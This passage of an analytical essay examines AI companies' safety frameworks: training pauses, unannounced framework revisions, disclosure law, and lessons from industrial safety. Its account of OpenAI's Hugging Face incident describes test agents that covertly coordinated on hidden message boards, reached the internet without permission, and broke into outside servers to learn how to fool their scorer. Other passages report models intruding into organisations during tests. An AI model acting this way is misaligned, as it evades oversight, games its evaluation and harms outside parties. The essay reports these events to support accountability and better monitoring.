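These decisions followed escapes that had embarrassed the company or alarmed its staff. They show that OpenAI will stop when a danger is obvious, but not that it would stop over an ambiguous test result, the case that worried Karnofsky. Safety may not have been the only reason for them. Siddiqui reports that by early September demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position may give up less by slowing its training.

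Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay to its next model's training, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It had also put off the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News.

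Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei says the delay also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

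Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American companies are so close together. But Anthropic kept releasing products for most of the autumn. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, notes that new versions of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came out on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The post also cites a larger sacrifice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

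Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* interprets the shorter wait as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

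The games suggest another explanation. Amodei wants the law to require the longer wait of every frontier developer, whereas Anthropic is taking on the shorter one alone. A company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't wait. Investors may also care whether rivals have to wait, so both explanations could be true. Either way, 14 days is a rough measure of how much Anthropic was willing to give up on this point without a law.

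Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a 14-day and a 60-day wait in a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and the 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on one speculative forecasting model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop.

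Competition leaves executives some choice, which complicates the comparison with operators. The pauses show this, since two companies that most often cite the race lost days, weeks and perhaps months without any law requiring it. The pauses don't show that either company could have stopped for years and stayed among the leaders. An executive can therefore cite competitive pressure as a reason not to make the longest pauses, but much less convincingly as a reason to refuse a short delay or drop a safeguard that would set the company back about as much. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's record similarly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

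Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that its investors weren't pressing for speed. The blog Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, a company that compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. The blog also says that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, so anyone who had read it knew the main news.

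If the prospectus did say this, Anthropic chose the delay before it had public shareholders, so the decision is weak evidence of how its executives will behave now that they answer to such shareholders. Amodei has said the company will review its progress in January, and by then extending the delay would cost people who have already bought the shares.

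## Who can see the deviation?

Shareholders, regulators and the public can hold a company to a safety commitment only if they notice when it changes. On a work site, coworkers usually know about a shortcut, but the people who wrote the rule often don't, so a routine violation can continue for years while the written rule stays the same.

A framework revision seems to be the opposite case. The company publishes the new text, usually with a post or a list of changes, and nobody has to admit to breaking a rule. But the new text alone shows readers only the current rule. To learn what changed, they have to find the old text and compare the two, or rely on the company's own account.

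### What companies announce

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested how much readers can learn from those accounts. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one. Seven had at least two numbered versions to compare: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu defined a commitment as any statement that ties the company to a practice, however weakly, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

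A material change, such as replacing "will" with "may", alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Outsiders could sometimes see the change in a company's own announcement. Meta plainly announced a large loosening in its April 2026 changelog, which said that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft announced a change only in part when it wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. A reader would learn that the schedule had changed, but not that the discussions could be half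 as frequent.

OpenAI's twelve-item changelog for version 2 of its Preparedness Framework leaves out one change entirely. A footnote ordinarily exempts a model from additional safety measures if OpenAI made it from a model below its "High" threshold by training a smaller model to imitate the original, training the original further, or storing its numbers less precisely. This is probably reasonable for most such models, but further training can also teach a model new skills.

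A silent revision is a material change that the company's own account of the revision does not identify. The term implies nothing about motive. Zhu gives two rates because it is debatable whether a partly announced change counts as identified. The eight pairs, out of twelve, that came with an account from the company contained 392 material changes. The companies did not fully identify 252 of these (64%), including 118 (30%) that they did not identify at all.

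| Revision | Material changes | Fully announced | Partly announced | Not announced | Share not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
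| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |

Of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, the company fully announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate is (31 + 27) / 86, or 67%, because it includes the partly announced changes as silent ones, while the lenient rate includes only the 27 unannounced changes and is 31%.

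Anthropic's account of this revision runs to more than 14,000 words and explains at length why the company dropped its pause commitment, but it leaves out some smaller losses. Anthropic had promised to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, even though it could not yet say where the thresholds should be. Version 3.0 contains no such promise. The company also moved its security audits to its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes them in more general terms. Under the old policy, Anthropic expected tests by "industry-renowned" experts, while in the framework it promises regular testing and independent review. Nothing in the account would lead a reader from the old policy to the framework.

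Zhu's rate counts all 86 changes equally, but some mattered much more than others. The end of the pause commitment probably mattered more than all the unannounced changes together, and anyone who read Anthropic's account would have seen it. A company could get a better rate by listing dozens of small edits and leaving out one large one. The rate therefore measures how completely companies describe their revisions, which is only part of how candid they are.

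### Do companies announce loosening less often?

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the share falls to 48% of all changes. That assumption is generous to the companies, since some of the new commitments may be weak, but the 75% figure does not mean that three-quarters of all changes weakened the frameworks.

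Companies also fully announced a smaller share of the changes that weakened a commitment than of those that strengthened one. In the eight pairs with an account, they did not fully announce 70% of weakenings (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54).

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is the clearest example. DeepMind removed the figure "2x", meaning a doubling of progress, from its threshold for AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts this as partly announced, since a reader would know that definitions had changed but not that this one had lost its number. The old threshold also covered a model that "can" speed up AI development to this degree, whereas the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A company can test what a model can do before the speed-up happens, but can observe that use only afterwards. None of the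 17 weakenings in this revision was fully announced.

DeepMind's next revision, version 3.1 of April 2026, is the main contrary case. It strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. DeepMind described the revision in just 358 words and left only three of the 27 changes entirely unmentioned, so a good account can be short. But even here, DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings.

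Accounts with more separate items tended to leave less out. The link with word count was weaker, although eight pairs are too few to be sure of either. The most complete record is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic is the only one of the seven companies to publish redlines. It has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them.

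### Changes with no account at all

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. The latest, from June 2026, changed 44 commitments. It replaced the limit on how often a model may lie on the MASK test with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Anyone with both documents can see this, but they would have to know to look.

Some edits are harder to find because the company doesn't give the document a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file under the same label or at the same web address. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected spelling, but Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework when it replaced version 1.1 in March 2025. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the new file, also labelled version 1.1, covered only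 models that exceed them.

An unannounced edit is the kind of framework revision most like a shortcut known only to workmates. Unlike a skipped pressure check, though, it may be possible to detect later, because the old file may survive somewhere. Zhu recovered fourteen documents from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. The Midas Project's tracker also logs some edits that the companies never announced.

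The archive can have gaps too. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework includes a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework. Readers therefore can't check the changes Anthropic describes.

### Two possible causes

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is structural secrecy, which Diane Vaughan used in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. In a large organisation, specialists each know their own part, and nobody can see how all the small departures add up. In the case of a framework, the people who write the changelog would describe what they set out to do and miss dozens of smaller edits, even if nobody had hidden anything.

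The other explanation is decoupling, an idea from the organisation theorists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, and later Nils Brunsson. An organisation keeps up a formal structure that outsiders approve of, while its actual work follows other pressures. A company that did this would readily describe its new safeguards and say less about the ones it had loosened.

Structural secrecy and decoupling both predict gaps, but structural secrecy gives no obvious reason for the gaps to favour one direction. If the gaps come only from specialists overlooking changes, strengthenings should be overlooked about as often as weakenings. Decoupling predicts that companies will announce strengthenings more fully than weakenings, and Zhu found this in seven of the eight pairs. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, in which the company strengthened ten commitments and announced them slightly less fully than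 the weakenings.

This slightly favours decoupling. The difference between the directions nearly disappears on the lenient rate, where companies left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Companies mention weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but they are more likely to be vague about weakenings. That vagueness fits decoupling well enough. However, companies also did not fully announce 62% of their new commitments, which a company intent on looking good would surely advertise.

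Structural secrecy might also produce some of the pattern. Suppose a team adds a new kind of report and drops a few old duties to make room. Its changelog will probably list the new report but not the dropped duties, because dropping them was a side effect. Zhu does not infer intent either, and suggests that the writers may simply be enthusiastic about what they added.

### How much weight the figures can bear

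Zhu designed the study, wrote the rules for classifying changes, and settled disputed cases. No other person classified the changes independently. Language models did the first round of classification and most of the checking. All were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. There is no sign that this favoured Anthropic, whose version 3.0 gets some of the study's sharpest criticism, but human coders would have been a better check.

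The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and whether it weakened a commitment, but much less on how fully the company had announced it. On that last question, two other Claude models had agreement scores of about 0.6 with Zhu's final codes, below the 0.667 usually needed for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial. The two models' strict rates were still within six percentage points of Zhu's on the same sample.

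The lenient rate (30% not identified at all) is less reliable than the strict rate (about two-thirds not fully announced). An earlier round of classification put the lenient rate at 53%, and it fell to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%.

Some classifications are debatable. Zhu treats Anthropic's first revision as silently weakening the promise to pause, because the company replaced the sentence containing it with one about acting promptly "to reduce interim risk" if safeguards were not ready. But version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training until the required security was in place, so a reader could reasonably say the commitment survived in a narrower form.

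The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. Zhu had no other industry to compare with, and nobody seems to know how fully oil companies or hospitals announce changes to their safety rules, so AI companies could be better or worse than most.

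### What the law requires

California and the EU both require developers to explain revisions to their safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with a very large amount of computing power to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification".

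Companies face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or breaching the framework, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum was $10 million before amendments, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A changelog that described a loosened threshold as a tightened one might break this rule, but one that didn't mention the threshold would be much harder to challenge.

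The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies that sign it to include a changelog with every update to their safety framework, describing "how and why" it has changed. They must give the AI Office, which oversees their models, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the update. They must also assess the framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and list any times they did not follow it. The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary for assessing or reducing severe risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

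Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that opts out of a chapter only loses the option of using that chapter to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code contains no fines of its own because its legal force comes from the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering a recall.

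Neither text requires a company to list each commitment it has changed. A California developer can satisfy the duty with a good explanation of why it revised the framework, even if the explanation leaves out a quarter of the changes. The European Code's "how and why" requirement is slightly stricter, but Microsoft's line about its "update cadence" would arguably satisfy it. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

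A redline would meet most of this requirement with almost no extra work, and Anthropic already makes them. But a redline marks a moved comma as well as a dropped safeguard, so the reader still has to work out which edits matter. In Anthropic's revision from 3.0 to 3.1, six of the 15 marked passages were editorial. Readers can sort through 15 passages, but a redline of version 3.0 would have marked most of the text. A redline with a short list of the important changes would be more useful than either alone.

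Zhu also found that the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. This is weak evidence that the law has failed, because the companies differ between the two groups. Anthropic also wrote its separate compliance framework to meet the law, so the legal duty may not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### The test results behind a change

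If companies listed every change, outsiders would know that DeepMind had removed the "2x" from its threshold. They still couldn't tell whether the company had chosen the figure badly or was getting close to it, and the same is true of the thresholds xAI dropped.

Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research in its compliance framework twice in the summer of 2026, on 8 June and 24 July. It said that the first revision better reflected the danger it had in mind, and that the second brought the document into line with the latest version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both reasons are plausible, but neither changelog entry includes the test results that would let a reader judge how close Anthropic's models were to the old threshold when the company replaced it.

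A stated limit on acceptable risk would help, because readers could see when a company changed it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes this argument, but all twelve companies it assessed scored below 25% on defining such a limit.

Regulators can see somewhat more than the public. Under the European Code, signatories keep detailed results of their evaluations, which the AI Office can request. In California, developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but they send assessments of models used only internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Amendments removed these internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to the Assembly's analysis. They are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist can't get them through a records request.

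On an oil platform, workmates who know about a shortcut can often judge whether it is dangerous, because they know the plant. The evaluators who ran an AI company's tests are in a similar position when executives move a threshold. Senate Bill 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public safety or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Loosening a framework is not in itself a breach of the law, so to be protected, an evaluator who disagrees with the change would usually need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose such a danger. Contractors doing the same work are not protected, because amendments removed them from the bill.

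## Who bears the harm, and what does experience teach?

An evaluator who disagrees with a loosened threshold can object, but most of the people a catastrophe would hurt never hear about the decision. On an oil platform, the person who skips a safety step is often among the first to get hurt. This gives workers a selfish reason to be careful that AI executives mostly lack, but it's unclear how much it restrains them.

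### Does danger make people careful?

The cap on Statfjord B hit one of the people doing the job, and British Rail's shunters died between the wagons they were coupling. But skipping a step doesn't always endanger the person who skips it. The road electrician's partner who sat in the vehicle with a newspaper was probably safer there than on the street, but this put the colleague in the basket and passers-by in more danger.

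Personal danger does not seem to strongly restrain workers from breaking rules. In the 1995 offshore survey, 43.7% of respondents said they had recently broken rules. But Hudson and colleagues also write in the same paper that violations are "actually not so common", so it's hard to know how often they happened. Driving gives clearer evidence, since speeding drivers put themselves at risk. The paper cites a survey of 1,656 drivers in which those who reported more deliberate violations had more accidents, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and exposure to the road. Drivers who reported more errors and lapses did not have more accidents. Hudson and colleagues think people bend rules because the gain is likely and the harm is not, and because they believe "it won't happen to them".

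Exposure may still have an effect, because the same people might break rules even more often if somebody else bore the risk. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who are subject to the same rule but face different dangers. Mascini's shipping supervisor, who took a risk with gas that he forbade his workers to take, is one small piece of evidence against a strong effect.

Exposed workers also have a chance to refuse, as the man at the coke factory did when he saw the danger and wouldn't let a crane lower him into the tank. People outside an AI company don't get a chance to see the danger and refuse.

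Executives may also have more to lose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An executive whose decision contributed to such harm could lose a job, a reputation and a fortune, but only if somebody traced the harm back to the company. A worker hit by a falling steel cap is injured whether or not anyone investigates.

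### A violation plus an error

Hudson and colleagues use the formula "Violation + Error = Death/Doom/Disaster" to explain why rule-bending usually goes well but occasionally kills people. Someone who skips a check nearly always assumes that everyone else will do the right thing. A crew that starts maintenance without proving that a system is free of gas may finish safely. But if somebody drops a steel hammer and makes a spark, the crew lacks the protection that would have made the spark harmless.

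As an invented example, suppose somebody leaves gas in a pipe on one job in 200, and a check before opening the pipe catches 99 of every 100 such mistakes. A crew that always checks will open a pipe full of gas about once in 20,000 jobs, and a crew that never checks will do so once in 200. Skipping the check makes the job 100 times as dangerous, but on 199 jobs out of 200 it makes no difference. A crew that has skipped it 100 times still has a 61% chance of never having opened a pipe full of gas.

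A loosened safeguard works the same way. When Anthropic widened the list of insiders that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop, the change had no immediate effect, and it will have none unless one of those insiders tries to steal a model and the remaining protections fail.

The formula fits AI companies less well because the two failures may be related. A dropped hammer meets gas by chance, but a thief looks for the missing safeguard, and an AI model trying to get round an obstacle may do the same. Removing the first protection then makes the second failure more likely, so multiplying the two chances as if they were unrelated understates the danger. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident recommends several overlapping and independent controls for this reason, and warns against assuming that any one of them is fully robust.

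The other problem is that Hudson's rule-breaker expects other people to follow the rules, while a company that loosens a commitment because of its rivals expects them not to. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival only if doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must admit the change publicly and stay more protective than that rival.

The exception makes some sense if the worry is a criminal who can use the rival's model instead, but much less if the worry is what OpenAI's own model might do by itself, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model safer.

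### What a quiet record proves

People who skip a check many times without an accident tend to conclude that it was unnecessary. Statistics can say how much they are entitled to conclude. Let p be the chance of an accident on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials in a row without an accident is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

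p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, there would have been more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident by now.

| Trials without an accident | 95% upper bound on the accident rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 7 | about 35% |
| 299 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% |

For n = 1,000, 0.05^(1/1,000) is about 0.997, so the bound is about 0.3%. For n = 7, 0.05^(1/7) is about 0.65, so the bound is about 35%. For a company with seven uneventful model releases, 35% is an upper limit on the chance of disaster per release, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be close to zero, but seven releases are too few to show that.

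Even after 1,000 trials without an accident, the true accident rate could still be at the upper bound of about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the next 1,000 trials would have a 95% chance of including an accident. That risk might be tolerable for a minor injury, but not for the harms in OpenAI's definition.

It is also hard to say what counts as a trial under a safety framework, which could be a model release, a training run, a test or a single conversation. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task on their own. If 10,000 agents had finished without trouble, the bound would be 0.03% with each agent counted as a trial, but 95% with the whole test counted as one. The smaller count is more accurate when agents can influence each other, as these did.

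Many trials also provide no evidence about the safeguard a company has loosened. If weaker protection against theft matters only when somebody tries to steal a model, a year without an attempted theft adds no relevant trials.

The formula also assumes that every trial is alike. A mechanic's hundredth valve is usually much like the first, although the new type of valve on Statfjord B shows that experience can mislead offshore too. AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release in the areas it tracked because their abilities were limited. The years without serious incidents were therefore evidence of weak models rather than strong safeguards, and they could not show what would happen once the models improved.

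Finally, a trial counts as accident-free only if somebody would have noticed an accident. According to KTVU, Anthropic learned that its models had broken into three organisations only after staff reviewed 141,000 test runs. Before the review, those runs would have looked like evidence of safety.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off so the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a research model the company never meant to release did most of what followed.

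In May, agents in training found a way to leave notes for each other, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Some also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. OpenAI's technical report says that responders traced it to agents in a hacking test using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July.

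The next day the agents built another board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

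Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any answer they had not earned properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got their answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

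The harm fell mostly on people who did not know about the test. OpenAI suffered too, since the agents took control of part of its research systems and the company delayed work so it could repair them. But it reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. The combination probably wasn't rare. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, OpenAI had trained the models in ways that rewarded persistence, and agents had got out onto the internet weeks earlier. It seems more likely that each factor was common and the remaining protections had been enough until then.

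### Loosened, never promised or failed?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have removed the relevant safeguard from its framework before the breach, so the breach is probably not strong evidence against loosening. The April 2025 revision had added attention to misaligned models inside the company, a change AI Lab Watch welcomed. The revision did loosen the framework in one way, by moving the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction from the first version's category for models that act on their own to a list of topics for further research. It isn't obvious that the old category would have changed what happened in July.

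OpenAI's promises about this situation were thin, however. For a model with "High" hacking ability, it promised safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and its framework leaves open whether a test counts as deployment. It promised to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development only at the higher "Critical" level. The framework also calls for testing models that almost never refuse, which is a sensible way to find out what they can do. But a model can be free to attempt dangerous tasks while somebody watches it, and OpenAI had not extended its monitoring to these tests. (OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework may contain other promises.)

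Some critics think OpenAI broke a promise outright. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnson also conceded that the wording leaves room for dispute, because a Critical model must be able to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and these flaws may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models qualified.

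In February critics said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment required for High models. OpenAI replied that these applied only to High models that could also work on their own for long periods. The framework supports both readings, because long-range autonomy appears in its description of the danger but not in its list of safeguards. By July OpenAI's defence was much weaker, because the agents had worked on their own for days.

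Even a clear rule might not have helped in time. Companies use tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a safeguard that applies only after the result can't protect anyone during the test.

Much of what went wrong was a failure in practice. OpenAI had tested the sealed-off environment, but the agents found unknown flaws in it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue looks like a mistake rather than a frontline violation, because OpenAI has not described any rule that required its staff to stop. It has since written one, under which responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

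So the incident provides little evidence about whether loosening a framework causes harm. But it shows that a company can leave a dangerous gap without loosening anything, and that the gap may cause no visible harm until the models become good enough to exploit it.

### Feedback that arrived

In 2026, AI companies had several chances to learn from smaller accidents, although the early part of the comparison with oil platforms suggested they might get none. KTVU's list includes Anthropic's three intrusions, one by Meta's Muse model during testing in August, and three by Google's Gemini in May. The harm from these incidents was far below OpenAI's definition of severe.

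There is some evidence that OpenAI did, beyond the temporary pauses in its training. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, it replayed the record of the July incident with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had studied the incident closely before running it. The September escape is better evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

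But these incidents all involved models breaking into computers, usually during tests, so companies can learn very little from them about whether their safeguards against biological weapons work. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal view, and the incidents that other companies disclosed suggest there may be more warnings, at least about hacking.

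Outsiders also depend on the companies for this feedback. Google disclosed the Gemini intrusions in September, four months after they happened, following an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They found the company forthcoming and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls in editing the report. They also did not examine how OpenAI responded to the warnings in May, so the public account of those weeks comes from OpenAI.

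## Is drift in management decisions a closer comparison?

The comparison between executives and mechanics is limited because a mechanic can't change the rule. But safety researchers also study the managers, owners and regulators who can. Before some of the worst accidents, these people used up a safety margin through a series of official decisions that each looked reasonable and followed proper procedure. Framework revisions are official decisions too, so they may resemble this kind of drift more closely than they resemble a skipped pressure check.

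### Three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, gave the best-known account of drift. He was a Danish engineer who began by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led him to study operators, the people who plan operators' work, and eventually managers and lawmakers. He concluded that disasters such as Bhopal and Zeebrugge did not happen because several unrelated mistakes coincided. The organisations had moved towards the accident over time, under pressure to cut costs in a competitive market. (He puts Chernobyl on the same list, though the competition is harder to see there.)

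Rasmussen's model treats everyday work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The first marks where the organisation fails economically, the second where people have more work than they will accept, and the third where the work becomes unsafe, perhaps irreversibly. Within the boundaries, people can do a job in many ways and constantly try small variations, which he compares to the random movement of gas molecules.

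Two pressures give the jostling a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to work, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move the work towards the unsafe boundary, so it will very likely end up there even if nobody intends it. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them up. People also can't see exactly where the unsafe boundary is, so they stop where they believe it is, and the distance between that point and the real boundary is their margin for error.

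Drift is hard to notice in a well-protected system, because removing one of several protections has no visible effect. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on what everyone else has already done. Rasmussen's map of the causes of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster included extra equipment that a shipyard had added, passenger numbers above the limit, pressure on the timetable, and the decision to move the ship to a port whose berths did not suit it. People in different departments had made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could see all the decisions together.

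The organisations that are supposed to supervise the company face the same pressures, so they can drift along with it. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition made insurers and national authorities ineffective as supervisors, and shipowners influenced the classification societies that certify ships.

This model fits AI companies better than studies of operators do. The companies cross the economic boundary when they fall too far behind to attract investors and customers. Their staff can also do only so much work, and Anthropic gave its testers more time after finding that a three-month deadline led to rushed work. The unsafe boundary is the point where an AI model's abilities exceed what its protections can handle. A capability threshold is the company's published estimate of where that point lies, so raising the threshold changes the estimate without making the AI model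 any less dangerous.

Rasmussen's model is a diagram with no measurements, so it can't predict how fast an organisation will drift, and after an accident people can make almost any history fit it. It also predicts that companies will loosen their rules whether or not the rules were too strict, so researchers can't use it to tell a justified revision from a dangerous one. Rasmussen warned that researchers have to study the control of each type of hazard separately, which is a reason to be careful about applying lessons from ferries to AI.

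### How NASA came to expect the damage

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket through a joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had known about the weakness for years. According to Sedlar and colleagues, who reviewed research on how people come to accept departures from a standard, engineers had found erosion on the primary O-rings in 14 of the previous 24 missions, including nine of the last ten. They had also found it on the secondary, or backup, rings. NASA put the rings in its most serious category, for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew.

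Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who wrote about structural secrecy at NASA, attributed the agency's continued launches to normalisation of deviance, the gradual process by which people come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing bad has followed. The booster's designers had not expected the O-rings to erode at all. When engineers first found damage, they treated it as an anomaly, analysed it, and concluded that the joint would still seal. NASA accepted the risk and flew again. The next decision started from that one, so similar damage now counted as normal and somewhat worse damage was only a small step further.

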